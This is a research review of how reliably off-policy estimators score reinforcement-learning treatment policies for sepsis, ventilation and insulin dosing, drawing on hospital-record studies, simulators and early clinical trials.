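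They would still have to choose $\Gamma$, which can't be determined from the data. Namkoong and colleagues suggest asking the doctors who made the decisions. Bruns-Smith and Zhou suggest comparing the hidden factors with recorded ones, for instance by assuming that no hidden factor influences treatment more than the vital signs do. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) calls the choice an important unresolved issue. Kallus and Zhou recommend using such analyses to decide whether to collect more data or run a randomised trial, not to replace either.

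## Do policy rankings survive a change of reward, time step or estimator?

Researchers have to choose a reward, a time step and an estimator before they can score a policy, and most report results for only one combination. A few studies have varied these choices on real patient records and found that the policies that ranked highest often changed.

A change in policy ranking means different things depending on whether the reward, time step or estimator changed. Two estimators applied to the same policy and reward are meant to measure the same number, so if they disagree, at least one is wrong. Two rewards define different numbers, so policies can rank differently under each without any error. Changing the time step alters the patient states, doses and evaluation at once, which makes its effects harder to interpret.

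### Random doses against doctors and algorithms

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran 17,550 evaluations on the standard sepsis task, one for each combination of ten policies, nine measures, thirteen patient groups, three rewards and five random seeds. One reward was +100 for surviving and −100 for dying in hospital, and the other two were versions of the SOFA–lactate and NEWS2 rewards described earlier.

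Four of the policies were trained by reinforcement learning, one with deep Q-learning and three with methods that discourage doses missing from the data (conservative, batch-constrained and implicit Q-learning). A fifth was trained by supervised learning to imitate clinicians. The other five ignored the patient's condition. One never treated, one always gave the maximum dose of both drugs, one chose at random between no treatment and the maximum dose, one picked any of the 25 doses at random, and one picked doses at random in proportion to how often clinicians gave them.

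The table shows most of the results from weighted importance sampling on the whole test set. Higher is better in every column.

| Policy | Survival | SOFA–lactate | NEWS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians (observed) | 61.5 | 9.5 | −4.39 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 89.4 | 13.8 | −4.10 |
| Deep Q-learning | 87.6 | 12.4 | −3.79 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 84.3 | 13.3 | −4.58 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 84.3 | 10.2 | −5.83 |
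| Imitation of clinicians | 86.7 | 15.5 | −4.22 |
| Random, at clinicians' frequencies | 86.9 | 16.4 | −3.78 |
| Random, all doses equally likely | 86.8 | 16.3 | −3.84 |
| Never treat | 84.3 | 13.3 | −4.58 |
| Always give the maximum | −89.1 | −12.3 | −4.62 |

Both random policies scored higher than the clinicians under all three rewards. Under the SOFA–lactate reward, the random policies and the imitation policy also scored higher than all four reinforcement learning policies. Conservative Q-learning ranked first under the survival reward, but the policy that picked doses at random, each as often as clinicians used it, ranked first under the other two.

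Under the survival reward, a patient who survives a full eighteen-step course earns 84.3, so the estimates for random dosing imply that very few patients would die if doctors picked doses at random. That can't be right, and since the reward is survival itself, the estimates must be wrong. Under NEWS2, the flaws in the reward could also be a cause.

In the table, never treating, batch-constrained Q-learning and the policy that picks between no treatment and the maximum all have the same estimate under each reward (84.29, 13.34 and −4.58). The value 84.29 equals 100 × 0.99¹⁷, the return of one survivor with an eighteen-step course. Most likely, a single patient has nearly all the weight for all three policies, and the ranking reflects how that patient did.

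Doubly robust estimation ranked the policies differently. Under NEWS2, always giving the maximum dose came second of the ten policies, at −0.19. But the estimates were close to zero under every reward. The imitation policy scored −0.54 under the survival reward, −0.35 under SOFA–lactate and −0.36 under NEWS2, although the clinicians it imitates earned 61.5, 9.5 and −4.39. Luo and colleagues blame errors in the estimated treatment probabilities and Q-values. They also fitted the Q-function using the clinicians' next actions instead of those of the policy being evaluated. The results therefore show that this implementation failed, but they are weaker evidence against doubly robust estimation in general.

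Recalibrating the estimated treatment probabilities moved uniform random dosing from above the clinicians to slightly below them under NEWS2 (−4.47). But random dosing that gave each dose as often as the clinicians did still scored higher than the clinicians under all three rewards.

Luo and colleagues also suggest that reinforcement learning could help some groups of patients. Among patients whose NEWS2 scores fell quickly but unevenly, conservative Q-learning scored −1.90, compared with −3.01 for imitation and −3.41 for clinicians. However, uniform random dosing also beat clinicians in this group, at −3.14. The groups are also defined by how patients' NEWS2 scores changed during treatment, which a doctor can't know when choosing a dose. In one group whose NEWS2 scores rose fastest, never treating scored 93.7 under the survival reward, while clinicians scored 23.0.

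Comparing policies with simple baselines is still an easy and useful check. If an estimator scores random dosing 25 points above doctors, a similar lead for a learned policy is little evidence that the policy is better. Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because an estimator can rank an absurd policy correctly and still rank two plausible ones in the wrong order.

### Changing the weights in a reward

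In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* (2024), Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues kept each policy fixed and changed the reward used to score it. They used records of 1,118 intensive-care admissions for covid-19 in the Netherlands. The policies set the ventilator's oxygen concentration and the pressure it keeps in the lungs between breaths.

The reward combined a term for changes in how well the lungs exchanged oxygen and carbon dioxide with a final term based on survival, length of stay and where the patient went after hospital. The researchers varied the relative weight of the two terms from 0.25 to 8 and trained 69,120 models. They derived two policies from each model, one that could choose any setting and one that could move only one step at a time from the current setting.

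Of these 138,240 policies, 17,182 scored well at first. The researchers then scored each of those with the five sets of weights it had not been trained on, a method they call *cross off-policy evaluation*. Only 9,635 of the 17,182 still scored well, so 44% failed.

Roggeveen and colleagues suggest that the failures may reflect overfitting or policies that don't generalise. There is another possibility. Let $\Delta_1$ be a policy's true advantage over clinicians on the lung measurements and $\Delta_2$ its advantage on the final outcome. With weight $w$ on the lung measurements, its total advantage is

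$$w\Delta_1+\Delta_2$$

Suppose a policy scores 2 points higher than clinicians on the lung measurements and 1 point lower on the final outcome. If the lung measurements have weight $w=1$, the policy beats clinicians by 1 point overall, but if $w=0.25$, it trails them by 0.5. Both results can be correct, even though the policy and data are the same. The ranking reverses because the policy trades a worse final outcome for better lung measurements, and comparing the two weights reveals that trade.

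A policy's advantage over clinicians is linear in $w$, so a policy that truly beats them at weights of 0.25 and 8 must also beat them at every weight in between. Testing the four middle weights therefore adds little beyond a check on estimation error. All six rewards also use the same components and the same records, so a policy that looks good because of confounding could appear to beat clinicians at every weight. With so many policies and only about 335 admissions set aside for testing, some would probably do so by chance.

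One policy in the top tenth had only positive results, but its model gave unusually low values to one combination of high oxygen and fairly high pressure. The researchers say this bias could disqualify the policy from clinical use, even though its recommendations looked reasonable.

### Changing the time step

Four-hour steps became the convention in sepsis studies after Komorowski and colleagues used them. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Yingchuan Sun and Shengpu Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III. The reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death, and the evaluation used no discounting, so each value is a survival rate in percent. The clinicians' value was 94.09.

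The policies were trained by batch-constrained Q-learning, which rules out doses that clinicians were unlikely to give. One version used a fixed estimate of how likely clinicians were to give each dose, based on similar patients, and the other trained a neural network to estimate this.

A policy can be tested on data with a different time step. To test a four-hour policy on one-hour data, the researchers repeated its dose level for four steps. To test a one-hour policy on four-hour data, they assumed it would repeat its first dose for the whole window, because the data no longer included changes in the patient's condition within that window.

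For each combination of policy step and test step, they selected the policy with the best importance-sampling estimate on validation data, subject to a minimum effective sample size. The table shows test results for the version with fixed likelihoods. Each cell gives the weighted importance sampling estimate, then the FQE estimate.

| Test data | 1-hour policy | 2-hour policy | 4-hour policy | 8-hour policy |
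|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-hour steps | 95.8 / 94.4 | 96.3 / 96.9 | 97.6 / 94.1 | 93.3 / 93.4 |
| 2-hour steps | 93.5 / 95.3 | 95.2 / 95.4 | 91.4 / 95.4 | 91.8 / 95.2 |
| 4-hour steps | 94.9 / 95.3 | 94.9 / 95.3 | 94.9 / 95.3 | 94.4 / 95.3 |
| 8-hour steps | 94.1 / 96.7 | 94.1 / 96.7 | 92.7 / 96.7 | 94.1 / 96.7 |

On one-hour data, importance sampling ranks the four-hour policy first and FQE ranks it third. On two-hour data, importance sampling ranks the four-hour policy last, while FQE has it level with the best. (These are two different four-hour policies, since the researchers selected one for each cell.)

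For 13 of the 32 policies selected across both versions of the algorithm, one estimator scores the policy above the clinicians' 94.09 and the other scores it below, so whether the policy counts as an improvement depends on the estimator. The widest gap is for a four-hour policy from the neural-network version, which scores 90.6 by importance sampling and 96.4 by FQE. At least one of those estimates must be wrong by at least 2.9 points, about half the clinicians' death rate.

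Much of this could be chance. For 29 of the 32 policies, the 95% importance sampling interval includes the clinicians' value, so the apparent gain or loss is within sampling error. The FQE intervals are much narrower but hard to trust, because the one-hour policy's estimate on one-hour data, 94.38, lies outside its own interval of 94.69 to 94.90.

Sun and Tang conclude that policies with one-hour and two-hour steps were the best and most stable in the version with fixed likelihoods. The evidence that these policies save more patients is weak. On validation data, policies of every step size reached importance-sampling estimates above the clinicians' value, but 6 of the 16 policies selected in this version fell below it on the test data. Such drops are common when policies are selected for high estimates.

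Shorter steps also make evaluation harder, because the policy has more chances to depart from what clinicians did. In the same version, the effective sample size was between 26 and 50 on one-hour data and between 306 and 341 on eight-hour data, out of about 2,750 test stays. However, a one-hour policy can respond sooner to a change in the patient.

### What a time window hides

More patients can't settle some disagreements between time steps, because merging several hours into one record discards information needed to evaluate a policy. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, showed that for a single decision, merged records are guaranteed to determine a policy's value only if, for each treatment, all patient histories merged into the same record have the same importance weight.

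Suppose patients whose blood pressure is rising and patients whose blood pressure is falling have the same average over a four-hour time step. The two groups are equally large, and doctors give a drug to half of each. The survival rate is 70% among both treated and untreated patients. A policy with one-hour time steps would treat only the patients whose pressure is falling.

Suppose the drug helps patients in the falling group and harms those in the rising group. Survival could be 100% with treatment and 40% without it in the falling group, and 40% with treatment and 100% without it in the rising group. The policy would then save everyone. If the effects were reversed, only 40% would survive under the policy. Both cases produce the same four-hour records, so no estimator can distinguish between them.

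A comparison of two policies can be more robust than an estimate of either policy's value. If the policies make the same choices for all the merged patients and differ only for other patients, the unknown part of their values cancels, and researchers can still tell from the records which policy is better.

Time windows can also put events in the wrong order. Suppose 200 patients start with low blood pressure, and doctors pick 100 at random to receive a vasopressor. By the end of the window, pressure is normal in 60 of the treated patients and 20 of the others. Of those with normal pressure, 10% die, compared with 40% of those whose pressure is still low. The drug therefore cuts deaths from 34 to 22 per 100 patients. But if the database uses the end-of-window reading as the state in which doctors chose the treatment, treated and untreated patients in the same state die at the same rate, so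 the drug seems to have no effect.

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) avoided this by ending each window when a treatment began and moving later measurements into the next window. They note that few reinforcement learning studies do so. Sun and Tang instead paired the information from one window with the treatment given in the next. This keeps the order right, but with eight-hour steps some of the information is many hours old by the time of treatment.

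### Similar values, different treatment

Lu and colleagues also tested how much the recommended doses depend on choices that researchers could reasonably make differently. They trained deep Q-networks on data from 7,956 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, using one-hour steps and a reward for lowering the predicted risk of death within 30 days, then changed one choice at a time.

| Change | Effect on the recommended doses |
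|---|---|
| Leave past treatment out of the patient's state | Vasopressors at every step, and higher doses of both drugs |
| Use four-hour steps | Vasopressors 40% more often, fluids alone 34% less often |
| Reward long-term survival and final SOFA score | High fluid doses more often; in one version, the maximum 40% of the time |
| Summarise patient history with another standard type of network | Fluids much more often |
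| Change only the random starting point | Different vasopressor doses, with similar estimated values |

Only the effect of leaving out past treatment has a clear explanation. Patients who have already had a lot of fluid or vasopressors are less likely to be given more, and they tend to do worse. If the state omits that history, patients who receive more treatment are compared with patients who were likely to do worse anyway, so the treatment looks better than it is. Lu and colleagues say their results give clear guidance only on this choice, yet three earlier deep-learning studies of sepsis had left past treatment out.

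The effect of the time step depended on the type of network. The longer, four-hour steps led policies to choose more high vasopressor doses with the original network and more high fluid doses with the alternative.

Different random starting points changed the recommended treatments but produced similar estimated values, so a study that reported only the values would have looked reproducible. Lu and colleagues conclude that the algorithm provides no way to tell which of these policies is better. Policies that aimed for long-term outcomes varied even more, although their Q-values were also similar.

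None of this proves that the policies are bad. Two different doses may be about equally good for many patients, as seemed true in the diuretic study described earlier. If the recommendations are unstable but have similar values, the choice of dose may not matter, or the data may not be able to show which dose is better. In either case, the data give a doctor no reason to prefer one policy's dose to the other's.

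### When estimates agree

Agreement between estimates is reassuring only if they could have been wrong for different reasons. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, the doubly robust and FQE estimates use the same fitted treatment probabilities, so an error in those probabilities can affect both. The study also averages three FQE models with different random starting points, which reduces chance variation, but all three are trained on the same patients and the same reward.

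*The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) suggests that evaluation may miss the harm done by resampling records to regular time steps, because the records used for evaluation have been resampled in the same way.

Lu and colleagues propose looking for recommendations that stay the same across many settings, then having medical experts judge them and epidemiologists estimate their effects by more stable methods. Expert review would be essential, because one pattern that persisted across settings in their own study was probably wrong. With both types of network, the policies gave vasopressors five to seven times as often as doctors did to patients with SOFA scores below 5. They also rarely gave the sickest patients the maximum doses of both drugs, which doctors commonly used. Lu and colleagues call these recommendations clearly harmful and suspect the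 models failed to account for how ill the patients were. Raghu and colleagues had also found too little treatment for high-risk patients.

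## How close are estimated returns to the truth when the truth is known?

With simulated patients, researchers can measure how far a policy's estimated return is from its true return, which hospital records don't allow. They estimate the return from stored data, then have the policy treat new simulated patients. With enough of those patients, their average return is the policy's true return. Tang and Wiens ranked estimators this way, though under conditions that were easy for all of them.

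Whoever builds a simulator also decides what its records leave out. In one experiment, *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) simulates sepsis patients and gives each a 20% chance of being recorded as not having diabetes, whether or not they have it. Nobody knows how much information real hospital records are missing in this way.

### Eight invented diseases

*EpiCare* (Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick, 2024) tested estimators on eight randomly generated diseases, each with 16 hidden states. The policy receives only eight symptoms as input, which overlap between states, and selects one of 16 treatments at each of up to eight steps. A treatment that suits the patient's current state brings remission at least 80% of the time, but each treatment suits only a few states. The reward is +100 for remission and -100 for a serious adverse event. Every step before either outcome carries a smaller penalty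 for the treatment and the remaining symptoms.

Choosing treatments at random earns −0.1 on average, while a policy that can see the hidden states earns 95.2. The benchmark, "standard of care", earns 39.3. It represents an invented clinician who knows how well each treatment works on average, switches treatments when one fails and avoids any that would worsen a severe symptom.

The data come from a simulated trial that randomises patients again at every step, with 131,072 courses of treatment for each disease. The treatment that works best on average is eight times as likely to be assigned as the worst, whatever the patient's symptoms. Every treatment therefore has at least a 0.8% chance of being assigned at each step, and no hidden reason for treatment can confound the results, neither of which is guaranteed in hospital records.

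Hargrave and colleagues trained policies with seven methods. Behaviour cloning copies the trial's choices, AWAC stays close to them, and TD3+BC mixes imitation with a search for higher returns. The other four were EDAC, a deep Q-network (DQN), implicit Q-learning (IQL) and conservative Q-learning (CQL). They trained each method four times per disease, which gave 32 policies per method. They estimated each policy's return from another 131,072 courses and then ran the policy on 1,000 simulated patients.

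The five estimators were ordinary and weighted importance sampling, step-wise versions of both, and a direct method that predicts returns by regression. The table gives each method's average true return, then each estimator's root-mean-square error, which counts large errors more heavily than small ones.

| Method | True return | Ordinary | Weighted | Step-wise | Weighted step-wise | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
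| Behaviour cloning | 18.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 6.7 | 12.3 |
| AWAC | 17.1 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 8.4 | 11.8 |
| EDAC | 2.4 | 32.7 | 61.4 | 35.6 | 36.7 | 23.0 |
| TD3+BC | 52.3 | 81.0 | 36.2 | 112.8 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| IQL | 72.5 | 37.1 | 35.0 | 38.3 | 30.7 | 46.9 |
| DQN | 75.2 | 35.4 | 10.9 | 57.9 | 44.4 | 93.5 |
| CQL | 78.0 | 37.7 | 10.7 | 56.0 | 46.9 | 106.4 |

Conservative Q-learning policies have a true return 38.7 points higher than standard care. Weighted importance sampling has an error of 10.7 points for these policies, so its estimates would usually show correctly that they beat standard care. The direct method has an error of 106.4 points, which puts a typical estimate at about 184 on a scale with a maximum of 100. For behaviour cloning, ordinary importance sampling has an error of 2.3 points, about an eighth of the true return.

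TD3+BC beats standard care by 13 points, but even the best estimator has an error of 36.2 for it. IQL beats standard care by 33.2 points, and the estimators' errors for it range from 30.7 to 46.9. An estimator could therefore show superiority with any reliability only for DQN and CQL, and only if the researcher chose weighted importance sampling. The researcher would have no basis in the records for that choice. Weighted importance sampling had the largest error of the five estimators, 61.4, for EDAC, whose policies are little better than random.

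Some of the error may come from how the study implemented the estimators. Hargrave and colleagues report that all five often gave returns above 100, and suspect that the large rewards at the end of a course partly cause this. But weighted importance sampling, in its standard form, can't exceed the highest observed return. The study also left out fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) and doubly robust estimation. Hargrave and colleagues expect other estimators to have the same limitations, but didn't test this.

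### Why closeness to the data matters

As in the sepsis records, importance sampling relies on few patients when a policy's choices differ from those in the data. If a policy always picks a single treatment and the trial gives each of the 16 equally often, only one course in 4,096, or 32 of the 131,072, would match the policy for three steps.

Behaviour cloning avoids this problem because it chooses each treatment about as often as the trial did. All the weights are then close to 1, so the estimate is close to an unweighted average of the observed returns.

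Hargrave and colleagues measured how likely each method was to choose the treatments in its training data. They found that ranking the methods by this probability gave nearly the same order as ranking them by estimation error. The table clearly supports this for the two imitators, behaviour cloning and AWAC. Their errors, averaged over the five estimators, are about 5 and 7, while those of the other methods are between 38 and 65. However, TD3+BC has the highest average error even though its training also rewards imitation, so closeness to the data can't be the whole explanation.

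The two policies with accurate estimates, behaviour cloning and AWAC, also perform worst. Both achieve less than half the return of standard care.

The study's correlations between estimated and true returns look even better for the imitators. With the four kinds of importance sampling, they are about 0.9 for behaviour cloning and AWAC, and between −0.33 and 0.19 for CQL. But each correlation compares policies from one method across eight diseases. Some diseases are easier to treat than others, and even an estimator that only averages the trial's results will reflect that difference. CQL's average returns vary little between diseases, from 75.6 to 80.0, which leaves little for an estimator to detect. The study doesn't report how well the estimates compare the seven methods within a single disease, which a researcher choosing among them would need to know.

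### How many patients a learned policy needs

No trial of this kind has come near 131,072 patients. The largest enrolled 2,876, and a typical clinical trial has hundreds. Hargrave and colleagues therefore retrained the four best methods on smaller samples. DQN was the first to beat standard care, at 2,048 patients. For one of the diseases, they give the returns at that size:

| Policy | True return with 2,048 training patients |
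|---|---|
| DQN | 52.9 |
| Standard care | 47.8 |
| CQL | 38.1 |
| IQL | 25.5 |
| TD3+BC | 15.4 |

With fewer than 256 patients, DQN did worse than random treatment. The study doesn't report how the estimators performed on smaller samples, but they would have had very little usable data. In the example above, a trial of 2,876 patients would contain, on average, fewer than one who matched the policy for three steps.

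Training on records of standard care instead of the randomised trial also lowered DQN's return for the same disease from 77.0 to −59.6 and CQL's from 79.4 to 54.3. Only CQL and TD3+BC still beat standard care. Hospital records are more like the standard-care records than the trial data, because clinicians repeat what they think works. Even with randomised data, making patients differ in how they respond to treatment cut CQL's average return from 77.4 to 60.5.

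Hargrave and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on what to expect in real care. That seems fair, given the size of the dataset and the lack of confounding. But EpiCare barely tests planning. The best discount factor they found was 0 for CQL and 0.1 for DQN, so the most successful policies were optimized almost entirely for the result of the next treatment. A sepsis policy whose benefit depends on a sequence of doses would be harder to learn and to evaluate.

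### Live performance in simulated diabetes

In *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris tested FQE in two simulators. One is a small grid that an agent must cross without touching lava. The other is UVA/Padova, a model of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies before human trials of automated insulin systems.

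In the diabetes simulator, a partly trained agent set the insulin rate at irregular intervals of ten minutes to two hours. The researchers kept one copy of its records unchanged. In another, they treated every ten-minute step as a separate decision, and in two more they averaged the data over two or four hours, as most clinical studies do. They trained policies on each version by behaviour cloning, IQL and CQL, repeating each combination 50 times, then ran the policies on virtual patients not used in training.

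In the grid, only policies trained on the unaltered records did better than the agent that produced those records. In the diabetes simulator, IQL and CQL also did best with unaltered records, followed by ten-minute decisions, two-hour averages and four-hour averages, in that order.

FQE's estimates did not reproduce that order. They were reasonably close to live performance for policies trained on the unaltered or ten-minute records. For policies trained on averaged records, FQE predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times the original agent's, on a scale where random treatment scores 0, but in live use those policies only matched the agent or did worse.

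Suppose the agent gives insulin at 0.48 units a minute for ten minutes and then none for the rest of a two-hour window. Averaging over the window turns this into a steady 0.04 units a minute. The patient's glucose responded to a short burst, but a policy trained on the averaged record learns that a low, steady dose has that effect. Averaging can also put a meal and the insulin given for it in the wrong order. FQE learns from the same averaged records, so it makes the same mistakes and scores the policy as if they were correct.

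Averaging may not account for the whole overestimate. The live simulators required a decision every ten minutes or at irregular intervals of up to two hours, so policies trained on two-hour or four-hour averages never ran on the schedule they had learned. That mismatch may explain some of their poor performance. A hospital could consult a four-hour sepsis policy every four hours, which would remove the mismatch. Frost and colleagues also note that they tested only FQE, with continuous doses and few patient measurements, and that richer hospital data may be less affected by averaging.

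FQE's good results on unaltered records are more encouraging than anything in EpiCare, because some of the policies it evaluated were clearly better than the agent. But FQE learned from 10 million recorded transitions, and the agent knew nothing about the patients that was missing from the records.

### Simulators built from hospital records

Researchers could also run such tests in other simulators, although the published experiments with these mostly compare learning algorithms. *DTR-Bench* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) provides four simulators, covering chemotherapy, radiotherapy, diabetes and sepsis. Algorithms did worse when the simulators included noise and differences between patients, and some never settled on a policy.

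ICU-Sepsis, a simulator that Choudhary and colleagues built from MIMIC-III, is small enough for researchers to calculate a policy's survival rate exactly. The rate is 78% for both clinicians and random dosing, and 88% for the best possible policy. The simulator includes only doses that clinicians had given more than 20 times in a given state. If a policy chooses any other dose, the simulator substitutes the average effect of the included doses, so a reckless policy can't do much harm. An estimator that rated random dosing as equal to clinicians' dosing would be right in ICU-Sepsis but badly wrong in a hospital.

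Confounding also carries over from the records into the simulator. Choudhary and colleagues estimated the effect of each dose by counting what happened next to patients who received it. If doctors gave high doses to patients who were sicker than their recorded state suggests, then high doses are harmful in the simulator. The policy's return in the simulator is exact, but it reflects this confounding. Choudhary and colleagues warn against using the simulator to draw conclusions about treatment.

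Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) designed *MedGym* to be a unified benchmark in which a patient's condition changes continuously and treatment can change at irregular times. They fitted a separate model to each of 770 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. The reward is based on a smoothed SOFA score with a penalty for vasopressors, and the benchmark tracks lactate separately as a measure of safety.

This separation shows when the two measures diverge. One comparison used policies trained on groups of similar patients, some acting on a fixed schedule and others choosing when to act. Those that chose when to act had a lower, and so slightly better, average SOFA score (7.16 versus 7.23), but they kept lactate in the safe range less of the time (88.4% versus 91.5%). Both differences are small compared with the variation between patients, and the researchers trained each policy only once, so the comparison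 is only weak evidence that the measures diverge.

*MedGym*'s experiments run the policies directly and do not compare the results with off-policy estimates. The paper also acknowledges that a model can reproduce a patient's recorded course and still be wrong about treatments the patient never had.

### A test of both gaps

Tests in a simulator measure the estimation gap but not the proxy gap, because the simulator's reward is defined as the truth. If real patients would accept a slower remission in return for milder symptoms along the way, EpiCare's returns would be a poor measure of benefit, but the errors in the table above would stay the same.

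A simulator could measure both if its builders kept the outcome that matters out of the reward:

1. Build a simulator with a late outcome that the treatment records don't contain, such as survival at one year. Include treatments that improve the recorded measurements without improving that outcome. *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (2024) gives a realistic model for these, aggressive cancer treatments that patients respond to well at first but that may harm them later.
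2. Simulate clinicians who act partly on signs missing from the records, and store the records of their patients.
3. Learn a reward from those records, train a policy on it, and estimate the policy's return from separate patients.
4. Run both the policy and the clinicians on new simulated patients, and score each on the learned reward and on the hidden outcome.

A learned reward often has an arbitrary scale, so the researchers would need to convert returns into death rates. They could fit a return–mortality curve to the simulated records, as clinical studies do with real ones, and then count the deaths under the new policy. Suppose 20% of patients die under the clinicians. The new policy's estimated return converts to a death rate of 12%, and the return it earns when run converts to 16%, but 21% of its patients die. The estimation gap accounts for four points of the error and the proxy gap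 for five. Compared with the clinicians, the policy was estimated to prevent eight deaths per hundred patients, but it results in one more.

*Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (2025) provides another useful measure, *surrogate regret*, which is the loss in the primary outcome from using the best treatment rule for a surrogate instead of the best rule for that outcome. Researchers could use a simulator to calculate it for a learned reward.

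No published study appears to have carried out all four steps. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) came closest in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They hid the true reward of a sepsis simulator, learned a substitute from answers about which of two courses of treatment was better, trained a policy offline, and scored it on the hidden reward. Their method, which asks about courses simulated in a learned model of the patients, needed about 225 answers to come within 20 points of the best possible policy on a scale from 0 to 100. Asking about recorded courses instead took about 642 answers.

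Pace and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the policy's loss, which has two parts. The first comes from errors in the model of how patients respond. It shrinks with more records but is larger when the records rarely include the treatments the best policy would choose. The second comes from errors in the learned reward and shrinks with more answers.

Their experiments report the policies' actual returns but no off-policy estimates to compare them with, so they don't measure the estimation gap. The reward is also easier to learn than it would be in a hospital, because the simulated answers are generated from the true reward with some noise, and enough answers would recover it. Learning a reward from discharge summaries or clinicians' choices isn't guaranteed to recover the true one, however much data there is.

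Other studies measure the harm from a wrong reward, but use one written by hand. Laidlaw and colleagues did this in their diabetes test, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) use much the same pair of rewards. Policies in this test learn by treating simulated patients, so their returns don't have to be estimated from records. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) gives a protocol for choosing both a reward and a policy offline when outcomes arrive late, but it covers contextual bandits, in which a decision doesn't affect later ones.

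Even the full design couldn't measure the proxy gap in a real hospital, because the simulator's builders would decide how the hidden outcome depends on treatment. But it could show whether the checks that clinical studies rely on, such as checking that a curve is well calibrated or that the reward predicts survival, would detect a harmful treatment that the builders had deliberately included.

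## What has happened when learned policies met real patients or trial evidence?

No randomised trial appears to have tested whether a treatment policy learned from hospital records improves patients' survival, function or quality of life. A short search of PubMed and the web on 6 December 2026 found none, but it did not cover trial registries or preprints. Reinforcement learning has been tested in large trials in other areas; for example, *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) tested a mobile app that encourages physical activity. But papers on medical treatment are more cautious. *The Helicobacter pylori AI-clinician harnesses artificial intelligence to personalise H. pylori treatment* (2025), which learned a policy for treating a stomach infection from a patient registry, warns doctors not to use the policy for new patients yet.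 *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, advises treating most recommendations from such policies as hypotheses.

The closest evidence comes from short studies of insulin dosing, from experiments with doctors and simulated patients, and from trials that compared simpler versions of the same treatment decisions.

### Insulin dosing

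RL-DITR recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained it on the records of 12,981 inpatients in Shanghai (*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, 2023). One part of the system predicts how a patient's glucose will respond to a dose. Another part searches for the doses with the highest predicted return, with a penalty for departing from the doses doctors gave. The return is based on a hand-written reward that scores each glucose reading between −1 and 1.

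The researchers estimated the policy's value by weighted importance sampling, then tested the policy on 16 inpatients for up to five days. The doctor in charge could reject any recommendation but accepted 90.2% of them. Average glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 mmol/L in the last 24, and the share of time in the target range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. Time spent below the range hardly changed, and no patient had a severe episode of low glucose.

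The trial had no control group, so it can't show whether doctors would have done as well on their own, but they might have. To choose the sample size, the researchers assumed that doctors' usual adjustments would lower average glucose by about 2.5 mmol/L from a starting level of 11, and with RL-DITR it fell by 2.5. The patients were in hospital to get their glucose under control and ate standard meals, so some improvement was likely whoever chose the doses.

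A later trial compared a related system with a control group. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 149 inpatients at three hospitals to insulin doses from either a system called iNCDSS or senior endocrinologists. Some of the same researchers worked on both systems, but iNCDSS is a separate machine-learning tool. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control*. Over five days, patients spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range with iNCDSS and 73.6% with the endocrinologists. The difference was 2.7 points (95% interval −2.7 to 8.0), which met the trial's standard that iNCDSS be no more than six points worse.

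Patients treated using RL-DITR improved by 24 points between their first and last days. When the related system was compared with a control group, its advantage was less than three points and may be zero. The two figures measure different things, but the contrast shows that a before-and-after comparison reveals little about who should choose the dose. A system that matched senior endocrinologists would still be useful on a ward that has none.

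Neither trial compared its results with a prediction made from records, so neither tested an offline estimate. Both measured glucose over a few days, which is too short to detect fewer complications or deaths. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* is a 2026 review of randomised trials of tools ranging from dosing advice to automated insulin delivery. Its main endpoints are also glucose measurements. Better glucose control probably helps many of these patients, but in NICE-SUGAR, more intensive care patients died when doctors aimed for much lower glucose levels.

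### Testing the AI Clinician with doctors

Imperial College London, where several of the AI Clinician's developers work, announced the system in 2018 in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*. Later studies have mostly examined what doctors do with its advice.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, doctors prescribed for 24 patient scenarios, with dose suggestions from the AI Clinician. Experts picked half of the scenarios to include both agreement and disagreement between the system and the original clinicians. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) notes that AI advice shifted prescriptions in written cases, and tests whether clinicians in a physical simulation would notice unsafe advice. In a similar experiment, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*,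 each doctor assessed six simulated sepsis patients by examining a mannequin and its charts. A researcher playing the nurse then asked for a fluid and vasopressor prescription for the next hour.

Such experiments can show whether doctors would catch a dangerous recommendation, but not whether the policy is good. The researchers designed the unsafe recommendations to be ones that most clinicians would consider inappropriate. The 2025 simulation study acknowledges that there is no ground truth in sepsis resuscitation. A policy that improved on current care would sometimes give advice that most doctors disliked, and an experiment built this way would count some of that advice as unsafe. Some of the experiments may not involve a learned policy at all. The registry entry for Imperial College London's *Impact and Safety of AI in Decision Making in the ICU* lists its intervention as a "Hypothetical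 AI".

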